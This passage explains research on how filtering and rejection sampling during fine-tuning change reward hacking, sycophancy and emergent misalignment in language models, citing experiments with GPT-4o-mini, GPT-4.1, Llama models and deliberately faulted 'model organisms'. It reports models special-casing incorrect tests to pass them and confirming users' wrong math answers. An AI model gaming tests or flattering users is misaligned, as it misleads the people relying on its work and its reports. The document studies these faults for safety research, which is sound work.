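Perfect removal can also fail if the samples come from a different policy than the one being trained. In 2025 researchers demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini and programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the incorrect one. The model wrote such special cases in 28% of its answers.

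The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected ones without cheating, and removed any remaining cheats. They trained the model on 146 honest answers without the system prompt. On new problems from the same source, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they kept the system prompt during training, cheating fell.

The theory of filtered fine-tuning explains part of this. Fitting the kept samples makes a model more like the sampling policy in every respect that the filter ignores. Usually the sampling policy is the model itself, so this has little effect. Here the sampling policy was the model under instructions to cheat. The filter tested only the final program, but the instructions had also changed the reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half the reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass them in about a third.

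This could increase cheating. Suppose, for example, that a model cheats in 30% of attempts when its reasoning focuses on the tests and in 10% otherwise.

| | Reasoning that concentrates on the tests | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Model under a neutral prompt | 10% | 12% |
| Model under instructions to cheat | 60% | 22% |
| Samples kept after removing all cheats | 54% | 0% |
| Trained model, if it learns only the style of reasoning | 54% | 21% |

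Removing examples of cheating lowers the share of test-focused reasoning only slightly. If the model picks up that style but remains as likely to cheat after such reasoning, cheating rises from 12% to 21%. Importance weights could correct for the change of prompt.

The same calculation predicts that cheating will fall in a model that starts with more test-focused reasoning than the data contains. Cheating did fall in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often before they were trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o, which started at a lower rate, cheated more afterwards.

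But a model that fit the data exactly would copy the honest endings as well as the reasoning, so it would never cheat on the training problems. The increase in cheating therefore depends on the model fitting the data incompletely and on how it generalizes from that fit. People discussing the experiment afterward proposed several rival explanations.

- **Mislabelled cheats.** An automatic judge may have missed some. The researchers found two or three by hand and removed them. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
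- **Selection of problems.** Filtering might remove the problems that invite cheating and leave those where talking about the tests is as close to cheating as the model gets. Drawing ten answers per problem makes this less likely, because most problems probably yielded an honest one.
- **Hidden signals.** Models can pick up traits from data with no visible connection to them, especially when teacher and student share the same base model. This might explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. It can't be the whole explanation, because on every base model, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

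The researchers did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have directly tested whether the reasoning mattered. The experiment was also small and used only one kind of task.

### Changing the prompt to reduce cheating

Developers can also change the prompt in the other direction. In **recontextualization**, they sample under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then train as if the prompt had been neutral or had even allowed it. Suppose a warning reduces cheating in the programming example from 5% of samples to 1%. After filtering, cheats make up 2.9% of the kept samples, compared with 13.6% without the warning. The model ends the round cheating less than the original 5%, although the filter still keeps cheats at a higher rate than other samples. In this example, cheating falls below its original rate only if the warning cuts the odds of cheating to less than a third.

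Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested an existing method with the same structure, bias-augmented consistency training. This method samples a response to a clean prompt, then trains the model to give that response to a version of the prompt containing a cue that triggers bad behaviour. They applied it to "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Reward hacking fell in 19 of 20 runs, by 48.5 percentage points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 19 of 20, by 17.5 points.

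Part of this may be damage to the models rather than better behaviour. Averaged over all the faults, models trained this way scored 25.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Models trained by generating and selecting responses scored about 52%.

The method also increased sycophancy by 10 points on average. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' wrong answers to math problems. Africa and Mani explain that these models often gave sycophantic responses even to the clean prompts, so training reproduced the sycophancy. Changing the prompt helps only if the model behaves better under the new one.

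Khalifa and colleagues tried a related technique, inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model to exploit the loophole during training and dropping the instruction afterwards. Cheating stayed below 20%, but the model solved fewer problems early on and only partly recovered. Removing the cheats from the fine-tuning data led to less cheating and better problem-solving.

### Rejection sampling on models with known faults

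Africa and Mani also tested ordinary rejection sampling on the model organisms, with an independent reward model choosing the best response to each prompt, as in RAFT. They did five runs on each of four base models.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 |
| Reliance on misleading cues | 8 of 20 | +1.7 |
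| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 |

Some faults increased and others decreased. Only the result for sycophancy is statistically strong, because sycophancy increased in 18 of 20 runs, though only slightly.

Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several responses makes a fault more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. But when they measured the relationship between score and fault for several other selection methods, it was mostly weak. The share of faulty responses usually differed by less than ten percentage points between the lowest and highest scores.

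A control without selection confirms that something other than selection reduced reward hacking. Training on one response per prompt, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, about as much as rejection sampling did. In the exact theory, training a model on its own unfiltered random samples doesn't change it on average. Taking the most likely tokens isn't random sampling, so it could suppress behaviours that appear in a minority of responses. But training on one random response per prompt also reduced reward hacking in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B.

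Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in the control, so selection may cause its growth. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is uniform. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

Results from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, covering five methods that train on self-generated responses, reward hacking increased every time, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more consistently, or that their cheats get better scores. Only the second explanation involves selection, and the evidence for it is weak. In the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, one method's scores were only weakly related to cheating, and the cheating rate stayed between 47% and 56% across the whole range of scores.
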